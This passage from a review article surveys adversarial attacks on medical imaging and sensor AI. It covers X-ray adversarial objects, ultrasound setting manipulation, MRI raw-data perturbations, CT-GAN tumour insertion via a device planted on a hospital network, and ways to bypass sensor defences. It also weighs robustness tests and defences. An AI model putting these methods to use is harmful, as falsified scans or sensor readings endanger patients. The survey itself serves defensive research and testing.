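Scanners also often collect too little data to settle what the picture is. MRI scans are slow, so the machine may skip many of the measurements. If it had only the first measurement in the example, 100, the pixels could be 50 and 50, or 90 and 10. The computer has to choose, and a standard way is to look for the x that minimises

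½‖y − Ax‖² + λR(x)

The first term penalises images that don't fit the measurements. R(x) penalises images that look unlikely, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Classical methods use a simple rule for R, such as total variation, a roughness penalty that some sticker designers also use. Newer methods replace R, or the whole reconstruction, with a neural network that has learned from earlier scans what bodies look like.

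Learned methods usually give clearer images, but they sometimes add details that aren't in the body or remove real ones. Buğday and colleagues reproduce two examples from earlier research, an extra fold in a brain and a torn knee cartilage that disappeared, both in scans that nobody had attacked.

### An object in the beam

Patients can't edit y, but they can change what the scanner measures by wearing or hiding something. A printed sticker would be useless against X-rays, because ink absorbs almost none of the beam. After passing through a thickness d of some material, a beam that started with intensity I₀ has the intensity

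I = I₀ e^(−μd)

where μ depends on the material's density and composition. The attacker therefore has to work with material and shape instead of colour.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, made baggage scanners produce misleading images by placing small 3D-printed metal objects in luggage near a prohibited item such as a knife. A program simulated the X-ray image of each object and adjusted the object's shape to mislead a surrogate detector. It also searched for positions that would work among other luggage without covering the prohibited item. The objects took up 1.78% of the image. Liu and colleagues report that the attack also succeeded on a commercial security scanner.

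Adding a piece of metal to mislead an X-ray model has been suggested for hospital examinations as well as baggage checks, but there are good reasons to doubt that it would work as well in hospitals. Suitcases often contain metal, so one more piece attracts little attention. Patients normally take metal off before an X-ray, and a radiographer who saw an odd shape in the image would probably repeat the X-ray. The models also detect different things. A baggage detector finds solid objects with clear outlines, while a model that reads chest X-rays may depend on faint differences between soft tissues. It is unclear whether that would make the chest model easier or harder to mislead.

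An ordinary chest X-ray is probably an easier target than a CT scan. Suppose the chest lets through 10% of the beam along one line, and an object on the skin lets through half of what reaches it. The detector receives 5%, as it would if denser tissue in the lung had absorbed the other half, so a button can look like a spot in the lung. CT measures the body from many directions, so the reconstruction can place the button outside the chest. Dense metal can still cause streaks across a CT image, but an attacker would struggle to make them look like a particular disease.

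### Changing the scanner's settings

Sound weakens as it travels through the body, so an ultrasound machine amplifies the echoes from deeper tissue. It also compresses a huge range of echo strengths into 256 levels of grey. Operators adjust both steps to get the picture they want.

A small adjustment to a scanner's display range can darken some tissues more than others in the image. Suppose a machine shows echoes of 0 decibels as black (grey level 0) and 60 decibels as white (255). An echo of 30 decibels then has a grey level of about 128, and one of 54 decibels about 230. If the operator raises the lower limit to 6 decibels, the first echo drops to (30 − 6)/(60 − 6) × 255, or about 113. The second drops only to about 227, so the brighter tissue looks the same.

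Byra, Styczynski and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks on deep learning models for fatty liver disease classification*, carried out a black-box attack on a network that detects fatty liver by changing how ultrasound images were reconstructed. They had the unprocessed echoes of 33 patients, so they could reconstruct each image with different settings. Their program varied the amplification of deeper echoes and the two limits of the grey scale. It raised and lowered each setting slightly, checked which change did more harm to the network's answer, and moved the setting in that direction.

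With the usual settings, the network was right about 27 of the 33 patients. The attack reversed 13 of those 27 answers (48%), which would leave the network right about only 14 patients. Calling every liver fatty would have been more accurate, since about 65% of the patients had the disease. In the other 14 cases, the program reached the researchers' limits without changing the answer. An attacker who can change only three settings has far less control than one who can change thousands of pixels.

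With so few patients, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is about 31% to 66%. The network also seems to have been trained on the same 33 patients' images, reconstructed with the usual settings, so the result is a poor guide to how it would perform on new patients.

The program in this experiment worked on stored echoes rather than adjusting a real machine. But a member of staff who can see the model's output while scanning could easily do the same physically, by adjusting the picture until the model produced the result they wanted. The saved image might look like any other ultrasound. An operator could also cause the same error by accident.

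MRI operators can often choose how much data to collect, and a network that reconstructs images from that data can produce a worse image when given more of it. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019) tested six networks for MRI or CT, five of which could accept different amounts of data. When given more data than they had been trained on, three of the five produced worse images, a fourth stopped improving, and only one improved as expected. *Robust Physics-based Deep MRI Reconstruction Via Diffusion Purification* (2023) reports a similar result for a method that was trained with a quarter of the usual data and produced a poorer image when given half.

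A dishonest operator could spoil an image by choosing what looks like a better setting. Controlling which false detail appears would be much harder.

### Small changes to the raw data

Attackers who can change individual measurements have much more control. Antun and colleagues looked for a small change r to the picture that would make a large difference after reconstruction. If f is the reconstruction method, they wanted

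‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖ to be large while ‖r‖ stays small

Researchers tested three perturbations of increasing size on a network that reconstructs heart scans. The largest distorted the image so badly that a clinician would have rejected it. The smallest would be more useful to an attacker, because it was invisible in the original picture yet produced a false structure that would be hard to dismiss as an error. In a test of another network, a heart-shaped symbol that the researchers had added to a brain scan gradually disappeared as they increased the perturbation.

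Classical methods were hardly affected when they received the same altered data. Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning typically makes reconstruction unstable.

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, thought this comparison was unfair because Antun's group had designed every perturbation to harm a network, so the classical methods predictably performed better. Genzel and colleagues designed separate perturbations for the networks and for a classical method based on total variation. They examined more than 25 networks, and in every set of tests some networks were at least as robust as the classical method.

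They suspected that the earlier networks had been unstable partly because of how researchers trained them. A network trained only on noise-free measurements can come to rely on tiny details that noise would normally hide. In one test with handwritten digits, a network trained this way failed badly when the perturbation reached about 15% of the signal's size. The same network did much better after training with random noise.

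*Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Zalbagi Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) used ten knee scans to test how perturbations designed for one kind of reconstruction method affected the other. Perturbations designed for a network did only mild harm to the classical method's images. Those designed for the classical method badly damaged its own images but had little effect on a network's. Both kinds of method were vulnerable to attacks designed for them. This explains how Antun's group could get its result without networks being especially fragile, and it suggests that an attacker would need to know which reconstruction method the scanner uses.

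The replies seriously weaken the claim that learned methods are less stable than classical ones, but they do not show that either kind is safe. The 2024 review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* found no conclusive evidence that learned methods are more sensitive to worst-case changes. Two years later, Buğday and colleagues still saw no consensus.

In another experiment, which may matter more for medical AI, Genzel and colleagues put a classifier of handwritten digits behind several reconstruction methods, including the classical one, and attacked the combination. People could still read the reconstructed digits easily, but the classifier misidentified them. A stable reconstruction method passes on a small change without magnifying it, and a small change can be enough to mislead the model that classifies the image. The test used digits instead of scans, but the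 same argument applies to a model that detects tumours.

### Aiming at an injury

In Genzel's knee scans, the attack hardly changed the middle of the image, where most injuries would be. Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* (2022) that this was partly because the attack had targeted the whole image. They used a public collection of scans in which experts had marked the injuries, and designed the perturbation to change only the marked areas.

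The damage there was much greater. In one scan, a knee ligament had a mild sprain. After the attack, one network's image suggested a fresh, more serious injury, and another's suggested an old tear. In a different scan, the attack made a torn ligament look more even, so a doctor might have missed the tear. A senior radiologist helped interpret these examples. The group had to shrink both networks to fit its computers and had not yet confirmed the results on the full versions.

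The perturbations were about as large as the thermal noise in every MRI scan. Thermal noise is very unlikely to have the same harmful pattern, although Morshuis and colleagues thought that similar noise might occur in practice. If a scan has 100,000 raw values, random noise spreads over 100,000 independent directions, and only about 1/√100,000 of its size, or 1/316, typically falls in any one of them. An attacker can put all of the noise in the most harmful direction. Genzel and colleagues also found that random noise did far less damage than designed noise of the same size.

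Morshuis and colleagues then used their program to test slight rotations, of up to five degrees in either direction, which a patient could imitate. At the worst angle for one scan, the sprained ligament looked fuzzy and could have passed for a torn one. Many nearby angles also lowered the image quality, so the patient would not need to turn to an exact angle.

Rotation is the closest the MRI experiments come to a physical attack, but software simulated it by turning a recorded image and calculating what the raw data would have been. A patient who turned a real knee would also move it relative to the coils that receive the signal, which the simulation did not include. The patient also would not know which angle to choose. Rotation was less effective than designed noise, as expected, since the attacker can choose only the angle.

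### Drawing a chosen detail

Morshuis and colleagues made an injury look different, but they did not choose what it would look like. Buğday and colleagues did. They drew a short white line in the middle of a reconstructed image and looked for a tiny change to the raw data that would make the network draw the line itself. Their program minimised

average of (new image − target)² inside the chosen area + average of (new image − original image)² everywhere else

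The first part makes the line appear, and the second keeps the rest of the image unchanged. The method would work with other shapes too. Buğday and colleagues suggest using pieces of real scans, such as a cartilage tear that the network would add to the image of a healthy knee.

They tested two types of network on brain and knee scans. They also made images with a simple formula that involves no learning, to check how visible the change was before the network processed it. The table gives the average similarity between the original and attacked images, where 1 means identical.

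| Network and scans | Images made with the simple formula | Images made by the network |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, knee, one coil | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| U-Net, knee, several coils | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| U-Net, brain | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| VarNet, knee | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| VarNet, brain | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The simple images hardly changed, so the networks clearly magnified the perturbation. But a short line should barely lower the similarity of a whole image, so a fall to 0.68 suggests that many of the U-Net brain images changed well outside the intended area, which a radiologist might notice. The VarNet brain images come closer to a forgery confined to that area. Buğday and colleagues also found that standard image-quality measures could not reliably identify images with false details.

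### Could anyone do this to a real scanner?

In all these MRI experiments, software changed data that a scanner had already recorded. Genzel and colleagues remark that medical imaging typically has no adversary, and they wanted to know how badly reconstruction could fail in principle. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues call an MRI scanner a closed system and point out that a broken coil or a moving patient can also disturb the measurements.

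To make such changes physically, an attacker would have to send radio signals into the scanner's coils while it is measuring. The walls of an MRI room are shielded against outside radio waves, so the transmitter would probably have to be inside. MRI uses small differences in frequency to locate a signal in the body, so a steady tone usually appears as a line across the picture. To draw a false injury, the attacker would have to vary the signal correctly from one measurement to the next, in time with the scanner. The attacker would also need to know roughly what the raw data will be before the scan.

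A malicious component inside the receiver could bypass the shielding, and so could malicious software on the reconstruction computer, though the latter would be a digital attack. Either would be more dangerous in one respect than tampering with a finished image, because the hospital would have no correct image to compare with the false one.

### Between the scanner and the archive

It is easier to alter a scan after the scanner has produced it than to make the scanner produce a misleading one. The computer that controls a CT scanner sends each scan over the hospital's network to an archive, where radiologists open it. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, showed that someone could alter a scan on its way to the archive.

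With the hospital's permission, a researcher entered the radiology department at night after cleaners had opened the doors, and took 30 seconds to install a small computer between the scanner's workstation and the network. The researchers could then control it wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. They scanned a medical dummy and confirmed that they could intercept the images, which crossed the network in readable form. The archive software's supplier told them that its client hospitals did not normally encrypt this traffic.

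The altered scans that doctors judged came from a public collection, not from this hospital. To add a tumour, the software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks its centre and fills the gap using a neural network. The network was trained on real tumours and uses the surrounding tissue to make the new one fit. To remove a tumour, the software does the same with a second network, trained on tiny harmless spots. It then adds noise to match the rest of the scan.

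Three radiologists examined 80 lung scans without knowing that anyone had altered them. A program that had won a million-dollar competition for detecting lung cancer also analyzed the scans. The table shows numbers of patients.

| Reader | Real cancers found (of 10) | Healthy patients called healthy (of 10) | Added cancers reported as real (of 30) | Patients called healthy after removal (of 30) |
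|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years' experience | 9 | 10 | 29 | 28 |
| Radiologist, 5 years' experience | 10 | 10 | 30 | 27 |
| Radiologist, 7 years' experience | 10 | 10 | 30 | 26 |
| Software | 10 | 10 | 30 | 26 |

The readers made almost no mistakes on the genuine scans, so the tampering clearly caused the errors. Mirsky and colleagues write that the software misdiagnosed every altered patient, but according to their table it still found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose tumours they had tried to remove. The radiologists thought a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

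The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The warning helped somewhat with added tumours, but these still deceived the radiologists 60% or 70% of the time (the paper gives both figures). For removed tumours, the paper gives both 87% and 90%. The radiologists also called some genuine tumours fake. This second trial had only five scans of each kind.

Mirsky and colleagues also tested cruder fakes, a kind of comparison missing from the sticker experiment on skin apps. They pasted saved pictures of real tumours into ten scans without fitting them to the surrounding tissue. One of the warned radiologists recognised all ten as fakes, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. The careful design therefore mattered, at least when the radiologist was looking for tampering. An unsuspecting radiologist might have accepted some of the cruder fakes.

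These attacks differ from most adversarial examples because the software read the altered images much as the doctors did. An added tumour is visible in the scan, so even a model that no small perturbation could mislead would report cancer. However, a digital signature from the scanner could reveal that someone had changed the file.

The CT-GAN attack is digital, even though someone had to walk into the hospital and connect a device. The scanner produced a correct image of the dummy, and the device could change only the copy sent to the archive. The attacker needed physical access only to reach the network, and Mirsky and colleagues also describe ways in over the internet. For an attacker with half a minute alone in a radiology department, the network cable is a much better target than the scanner. It gives control over every part of the finished image, and the attacker doesn't have to predict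 the raw data or know how the scanner processes them.

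## Do digital robustness tests predict what happens in the clinic?

The MRI attacks changed data in software, and so did most of the attacks on models that analyze skin images, pathology slides and heartbeats. Developers usually test a model's robustness the same way, by attacking stored files and counting how often the model is still right. The results poorly predict what would happen in a clinic. They can understate robustness because the test includes perturbations that no camera would record, and they can overstate it because the test leaves out physical changes larger than its size limit.

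*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan, 2025) reports a typical digital test of five networks that classify dermoscopic images. The test used AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and scores a model against the strongest. All five networks were highly vulnerable after ordinary training. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, raised the best design's accuracy under attack to about 74%. Networks built to run on phones were much harder to defend.

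None of the altered images had passed through a camera, and the test limited the size of every perturbation. The paper presents these results as a guide to patient safety, but they may not show how vulnerable skin apps, which often run on phones, are in the clinic.

### A dot outside the limit

A common limit for such tests is an L∞ size of 4/255 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, or 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A model is robust within this limit if

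f(x + δ) = f(x)  for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255

Now suppose a dot on the lens covers 3% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 1,505 pixels, and changes all three colour channels by 0.5. The dot is about 44 pixels across. Its sizes, compared with those of a change of 4/255 to every value in the image, are:

| Change | L∞ size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 everywhere | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | √(150,528 × (4/255)²) ≈ 6.1 |
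| Dot covering 3% | 0.5 | √(4,516 × 0.5²) ≈ 33.6 |

The dot is about 32 times the limit by L∞ and more than five times as large as the other change by L2. Even a mathematical proof that the model is robust within 4/255 doesn't cover the dot, so the model might ignore it or might miss every melanoma when it is present.

Ordinary photography also produces changes that exceed the limit but that a dermatologist would hardly notice. If a picture gets 10% brighter, a pixel value of 200 rises by 20, five times the limit. If the phone moves enough to shift the picture by one pixel, values along a sharp edge between a dark mole (80) and the skin around it (180) change by 100, or 25 times the limit.

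Raising the limit until it includes the dot doesn't work. With an L∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker could set every value in any picture to 0.5. Pictures of a melanoma and a harmless mole would become the same grey square, so no model could classify both correctly. An L2 limit of 33.6 has a similar problem, because it would let the attacker paint over a whole mole that covers up to about 5% of the picture and is 100 steps darker than the skin.

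A better test would be based on what the attacker can do. For a dot on the lens, the test could try only dots that a printer and a lens can produce, as Li and colleagues did for their camera stickers. This allows far fewer changes than a raised limit would, but still includes the attack being tested.

### Attacks that lose their effect

Digital tests can also exaggerate the danger, because printing and photography destroy many perturbations. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compares digital and printed versions of the same patches. Without a patch, the object detectors' average confidence was 0.97. Digital patches lowered it to 0.66, but printed ones lowered it only to 0.90, which is less than a quarter of the digital effect. Ono and colleagues' false heartbeats lost even more of their effect when tested in a live recording instead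 of on stored data.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a smaller loss, with its patches keeping high success rates in physical tests. However, one of its two physical experiments used printed photos of pictures that already contained the patch. This tests whether the patch survives being printed and photographed, but not whether it works on a real car seen from changing angles.

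Both results can be right, because some patterns survive capture much better than others. Researchers therefore can't estimate an attack's physical success rate by applying a fixed reduction to its digital one. The ranking of attacks can also change between digital and physical tests, as it did with the printed ballots.

*Ethical Testing in the Real World*, a 2020 critique, makes a related complaint about how researchers report their results. It discusses a group that designed patches to hide people from detectors. The group suggested that security systems might be vulnerable, but did most of its testing by inserting the patches into existing images. The critique argues that even a wide variety of digital images cannot replace a physical test.

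Physical tests also have weaknesses. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark for patches on road signs, points out that researchers photograph their patches from different distances and in different light, and sometimes use different printers, which makes the results hard to compare. As a compromise, it inserts simulated patches into photographs of real driving scenes. Only the patch is simulated, but how a real patch would appear to a camera is still in doubt.

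### How often do answers change without an attacker?

An attack on a medical model has to do more damage than simply taking a second photograph would. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues measured how often a new photograph changes the answer of a commercial network certified in Europe. They took 2,744 dermoscopic images of 385 lesions under standardised conditions, varying only the zoom, rotation and moment of capture. The network's answer changed with a probability of 7.5% (95% confidence interval 5.8–9.2%), or about once in every 13 images.

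The 30% that Young and colleagues found is the share of lesions for which any two photographs led to different answers, while the 7.5% applies to each further image. Zimmermann's group had about seven images of each lesion. If each of the six further images had an independent 7.5% chance of changing the answer, about 37% of lesions (1 − 0.925⁶) would have at least one change.

The true share is probably lower, because the answer keeps changing for the same borderline moles and never for clear-cut ones. Still, the calculation shows how much a dishonest operator might gain just by retaking the picture and keeping the preferred answer.

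Accuracy can also depend on the camera. Healio's *Researchers find flaws in convolutional neural networks for melanoma diagnosis* (2020) summarises a letter by Du-Harpur and colleagues, who found that accuracy differed between images from an iPhone, a Samsung device and a digital camera. They thought differences in colour balance might partly explain this. They also produced wrong answers by altering the colour balance or rotating the image, and called both changes adversarial attacks.

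A phone camera may make skin look slightly yellow by accident. An attacker who tries many colour settings within the same range and keeps the one that hides a melanoma will do more harm. Ordinary photographs therefore give a baseline for the harm an attack can do, not an upper limit.

Results for chest X-rays are more reassuring. In *CheXphotogenic*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2020) ran eight models on 668 X-rays and on smartphone photographs of the same X-rays. None of the developers had adjusted their models for photographs. The average AUC fell only from 0.871 to 0.856. On another measure of accuracy, all eight models did significantly worse on the photographs, but five still did not differ significantly from radiologists.

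So the loss from photographing an X-ray can be small, at least when the whole chest is in view. If adding a patch to a photographed X-ray lowered the AUC to 0.5, the photography could not explain the drop. The same drop would be much harder to interpret if the model already failed on photographs without a patch.

Many published success rates don't account for mistakes the model would make on a new photograph without any attack. Researchers often attack only the images that a model classified correctly at first. Suppose a skin model catches 100 melanomas but would miss 8 of them in a second ordinary photograph. A sticker that has no effect would appear to have an 8% success rate.

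### Can software imitate a second photograph?

Researchers could skip much of the physical work if simulated photographs behaved like real ones. Several groups have used simulated changes to test skin models. For *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*, Maron, Schlager and colleagues started with 319 images of biopsy-confirmed melanomas and harmless moles. They made one altered set to imitate poor image quality and another to measure whether answers stay the same after small changes. All four networks they tested were susceptible to both kinds of change. The group keeps the correct diagnoses secret and scores the answers itself, so developers can't tune a model to the test.

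A digital robustness test can expose a fragile model, but a good score is less informative because real photographs vary in ways the software may leave out. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* tested three kinds of network on artificially altered images and on repeated photographs of the same lesions, and all three were unstable on both.

Young and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison on one collection of images. Rotating, flipping, brightening or changing the contrast of the files produced inconsistent answers for 16 of 101 lesions (15.8%), compared with 30% for real repeated photographs. The photographs were a harder test because they varied more than the altered files did. But a developer who had run only the software test would have expected about half as many inconsistent answers as the photographs produced.

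The clearest evidence comes from an attempt to make a model more stable. *Using Multiple Dermoscopic Photographs of One Lesion Improves Melanoma Classification* (Hekler, Maron and colleagues, 2023) examined 656 suspicious lesions at eight German hospitals. Dermatologists took six photographs of each lesion, varying the angle, the position and the type of light. The researchers then compared the model's output for one photograph with its average output over several real photographs and its average output over one photograph and altered copies of it.

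The study measured stability as the gap between the model's highest and lowest confidence across a series of three photographs of the same lesion. The mean gap was 0.149 with single photographs. Averaging over real photographs reduced it to 0.115. Averaging over altered copies did not reduce it, even though the copies improved the AUC about as much as the real photographs did.

Earlier studies had found that altered copies make a model more stable. Hekler and colleagues observed that this seemed to hold only when the test series was also artificial and came from the same kind of data. A model can therefore be stable under simulated changes in rotation and brightness but still give different results for two real photographs of the same subject. A defence against physical attacks could likewise pass a digital test and still fail against a physical attack.

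### What a convincing test would need

A good test would follow the same cases from the file to the patient, to find out where an attack stops working.

| Version of the same case | Likely reason if the attack first fails here |
|---|---|
| Altered file | The pattern does not fool this model |
| Simulated photograph | Blur, noise or a changed angle destroys the pattern |
| Photograph of the real pattern with a screen or dummy | The simulation left out something about the printer, the light or the camera |
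| Photograph of the real pattern with a patient | Movement, hair, reflections or the way staff take the picture |

*CheXphoto* (Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2020) covers most of this sequence for chest X-rays, but includes no attacks. It provides 10,507 X-rays as both simulated photographs and real photographs of a monitor, and the original files are also available. A computer displayed each X-ray and told a phone on a tripod when to take the picture, so that no image was skipped or matched with the wrong file. Between batches, the researchers changed rooms, switched lights on or off, moved the tripod or swapped a glossy screen for a matt one. A doctor also photographed 1,000 of the X-rays with a handheld phone. Researchers could add a patch to these X-rays and measure its effect at each stage.

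The test also needs a harmless pattern of the same size. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) used life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting and displayed patches on a screen. It also tested a black screen and a patch of random noise, which separates the effect of the patch's design from the effect of covering part of the target.

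Random patterns can seem to work as attacks. In *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, a digital study of chest X-rays, designed perturbations produced the chosen label for nearly all images at the larger of two sizes. Random ones produced the labels "normal" and "pneumonia" for roughly 30–45% of images. The models had only three possible answers, so many of those images would probably have received the same label without any perturbation. The design clearly mattered here, but a weaker attack with a success rate of 45% would have done no better than random patterns.

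Using the same patients for every pattern makes a difference easier to detect. If b is the number of melanomas missed only with the designed dots, c the number missed only with the random dots, and n the total, the difference between the two miss rates and its approximate 95% interval are

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Suppose a model misses 35 of 100 melanomas with designed dots and 20 with random dots, and 15 melanomas are missed both times. Then 20 are missed only with the designed dots (b) and 5 only with the random dots (c), so the difference is 15 percentage points, with an interval of about 6 to 24. With two separate groups of 100 patients, the same miss rates would give an interval of about 3 to 27. The formula assumes one lesion per patient, because several moles on one person provide less information than the same number on different people.

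An overall success rate can hide differences between conditions. *AdvScene* argues that researchers should measure the range of conditions in which a fixed patch works, not only whether it works. For a skin app, that means reporting results separately for each phone, distance and type of lighting. Otherwise, a sticker that works half the time on each of two phones could get the same overall rate as one that always works on the first phone and never on the second, even though they pose different threats.

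Doctors should see the images too, because they may notice the alteration and their diagnosis shows whether the correct answer is still visible. If a smudge hides a melanoma from the dermatologist as well, the picture is too poor to use, and the model's mistake is little evidence of a flaw in the model.

A test of a defence must let the attacker know about the defence and adapt to it. Neethunath and colleagues note that attacks adapted this way have broken many defences. For example, if an app began cropping out stickers beside the mole, it would look safe when tested with the old attack, but an attacker who knew about the cropping would move the pattern.

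### Where the medical studies fall short

Most medical studies have no physical stage. Two studies tested skin models on physical changes, but the drawing experiment did not include repeated clean photographs, and the sticker experiment apparently did not include random dots. Ono and colleagues' heartbeat experiment comes closest to a paired test because it used both stored and live data, but it had only one volunteer.

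Doctors took part in several studies, mostly to judge altered files. The radiologists in the CT-GAN experiment and the clinicians who compared heart recordings never saw what a physical attack would have produced. Few studies tested several devices, and almost none tested attackers who adapt to a defence, partly because few of the physical experiments on medical models included a defence.

Of the missing data, repeated clean photographs would be the easiest to obtain. They require no attack, printer or access to the model's design, and some already exist. ISIC Archive's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions* contains 117 series of five photographs, taken one after another, from 66 patients. Before designing any stickers, a research group could run its model on these to learn how many changed answers to expect when a photograph is retaken without an attack.

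## Which defences help, and what do regulators require?

Repeated photographs show how often a model changes its answer without an attack. To protect patients, a clinic also has to block or detect attacks. Defences exist at every step of the acquisition chain, but each leaves other steps open to attack.

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | False alarms and other costs | Tested on a medical device? |
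|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding, filters, differential wiring | Much of the radio interference that wires pick up | Light or sound that reaches the sensor, changes to the body | No false alarms, but extra parts and space | Partly, on implant leads |
| Random pauses in the sensor's own signal | Outside signals that continue during a pause | Attackers who react quickly enough, changes to the body | Extra measurements, some alarms from noise | Yes, on a drop counter, where it failed |
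| Agreement between sensors | A false reading from one sensor | Matching false readings from both | Many false alarms, or missed emergencies | Only on stored patient recordings |
| Lens checks and repeat photographs | Smudges on the lens, patterns that work from few angles | Patterns designed for many angles | Alarms from dirt and uneven light, more work for staff | Apparently not against an attack |
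| Adversarial training | Changes like those used in training | Other kinds of change | Often more mistakes on ordinary images | Only on stored medical images |
| Certified patch defence | One patch up to a set size | Several patches, smudges across the picture | Slightly more mistakes, and it may hide small lesions | No, on everyday photographs |
| Digital signature | Edits after capture | Everything that happens before capture | Rejects files that someone has harmlessly re-saved | Irrelevant to physical attacks |

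There is little evidence of how well defences work, even those that engineers have known for decades. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) lists 34 works on attacks that use light, sound, electricity or electromagnetic waves. Fewer than half of them evaluated a countermeasure, and the survey calls the effectiveness of the proposed countermeasures "mostly theoretical".

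### Keeping interference out of the wiring

A metal shield around a circuit weakens radio waves before they reach the wires. In an experiment by Foo Kune and colleagues that the survey describes, even a shield with large gaps weakened the false signal by 40 decibels. Decibels convert to a ratio of powers by

power ratio = 10^(decibels/10)

so the attacker would need 10,000 times as much power for the same effect. By the inverse-square rule, an attacker with the same transmitter would have to come 100 times closer.

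Shields need openings for cables, buttons and lenses, and these openings weaken them. Some sensors must also stay exposed to work, as Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020) point out in *SoK: A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*. Blocking all light from a camera would protect it from lasers but also stop it from working. An opaque cover around an infusion pump's drop counter is more practical, since the counter only needs its own light.

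Filters remove frequencies that the device does not need. Foo Kune and colleagues found that one filter weakened high-frequency interference in a headset by 40 decibels while letting speech through. But a filter cannot remove a false heartbeat that is as slow as a real one. The filter also has to come before the amplifier, because an amplifier can turn fast interference into the kind of constant error that overheated the incubator. According to the same survey, this placement can make the constant error up to 12.5 times smaller, but the parts may be bulky and add noise.

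Differential wiring carries a signal on two wires with opposite signs and subtracts one from the other. If the interference m is the same in both, it disappears:

(s/2 + m) − (−s/2 + m) = s

Subtracting one wire's signal from the other's doesn't remove all interference, because the wires are never perfectly matched. If interference adds 100 millivolts to one wire and 99 to the other, 1 millivolt remains, which is as large as the heart's signal at the skin. Foo Kune and colleagues measured an improvement of up to 30 decibels, which means an attacker would need up to about 1,000 times the power. Zhang and Rasmussen (2022) showed in *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Differential Signaling* that this protection weakens sharply outside the frequencies a circuit is designed for, though they tested data cables, not medical devices.

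None of these measures tries to recognise an attack, so they raise no false alarms, but the device also gives no warning when an attacker overcomes them.

### Pauses that an attacker cannot predict

Some sensors send out a signal and measure what comes back, as a drop counter does with infrared light. In 2015, Shoukry and colleagues proposed PyCRA, which switches the signal off at random moments. If the detector still receives light during a pause, the light must come from another source.

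The attacker can try to stop transmitting whenever the sensor pauses, but noticing the pause takes time. PyCRA relies on catching the attacker's signal during that delay. The defender must therefore measure faster than the attacker can react, but medical sensors often measure slowly because drops and heartbeats are slow.

Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) exploited this in *Sampling Race*. They added PyCRA's check to a real medical drop counter and bypassed it completely with cheap electronics. They concluded that no defence of this kind worked effectively across different sensors. Random pauses could still help, since a faster detector would leave the attacker less time, but faster measurement needs more computing, which is a drawback in a small battery-powered device.

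Zhang and Rasmussen proposed a related check for sensors that send out nothing, such as thermometers. The device switches the sensor on and off in a secret order. While the sensor is off, its output should be close to zero, so anything larger must have entered through the wiring. To falsify one measurement, an attacker has to guess n secret choices correctly, and the chance of doing so is

P = (1/2)ⁿ

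With ten choices, this is 1 in 1,024. The device has to take 20 samples for every reading, two for each choice. The method should catch radio interference in the wires, but probably not sound that shakes a pressure sensor's diaphragm, because switching off the sensor would also remove the false signal that the sound creates.

Heart muscle cannot contract again for a short time after a beat. Foo Kune and colleagues proposed that a pacemaker use this to check suspicious beats, by sending a small pulse right after each one. The muscle should not respond if the beat was real, so a response shows that it was false. They tried this only on a simulated heart, and doctors would need to know much more about its safety before using it in patients.

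All these checks assume that the body is behaving normally. In *Physical Noninvasive Attacks on Photoplethysmogram by Computer Controlled Blood Pressure Cuff*, Yoshida, Sawano and colleagues (2023) made the peaks in an optical pulse signal disappear by squeezing the wearer's upper arm. The sensor's light worked normally, so a random pause would not have revealed the attack.

A device that detects an attack also has to respond to it. The 2019 survey found that many papers don't address how it should do this. The device can fall back on a safe default, but what is safe depends on the patient. A pacemaker might pace at a fixed rate, and an insulin pump might stop correcting doses automatically and return to a preset background rate. If an infusion pump responded by stopping, a patient who depended on the drug could die, so an attacker could do harm just by triggering the alarm.

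### When two sensors disagree

A false signal in one sensor should conflict with what the others measure. If an ECG shows no heartbeat but a fingertip sensor still shows a regular pulse, one of them is probably wrong. In Help Net Security's *If you can’t patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven recommends checking whether readings are plausible, because attackers can spoof or tamper with sensors.

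The rule for combining sensors determines which attack becomes easier. Suppose each of two sensors falsely signals an emergency in 5% of measurements, independently of the other. If either can set off the alarm, the false alarm rate rises to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²). If both must agree, the rate falls to 0.25% (0.05²). The second rule produces far fewer false alarms on an ordinary ward, but it lets an attacker silence a true alarm by falsifying only one sensor.

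Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026), in *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, measured this effect with 627 recordings from intensive care. Each recording contained both an ECG and an optical pulse signal, and had an alarm that experts had judged true or false. Software then replaced or altered ten-second pieces of one or both signals. The attacks digitally changed samples on the way from the sensor to the hospital's systems, but a physical attack that produced the same values would look identical to the receiving software.

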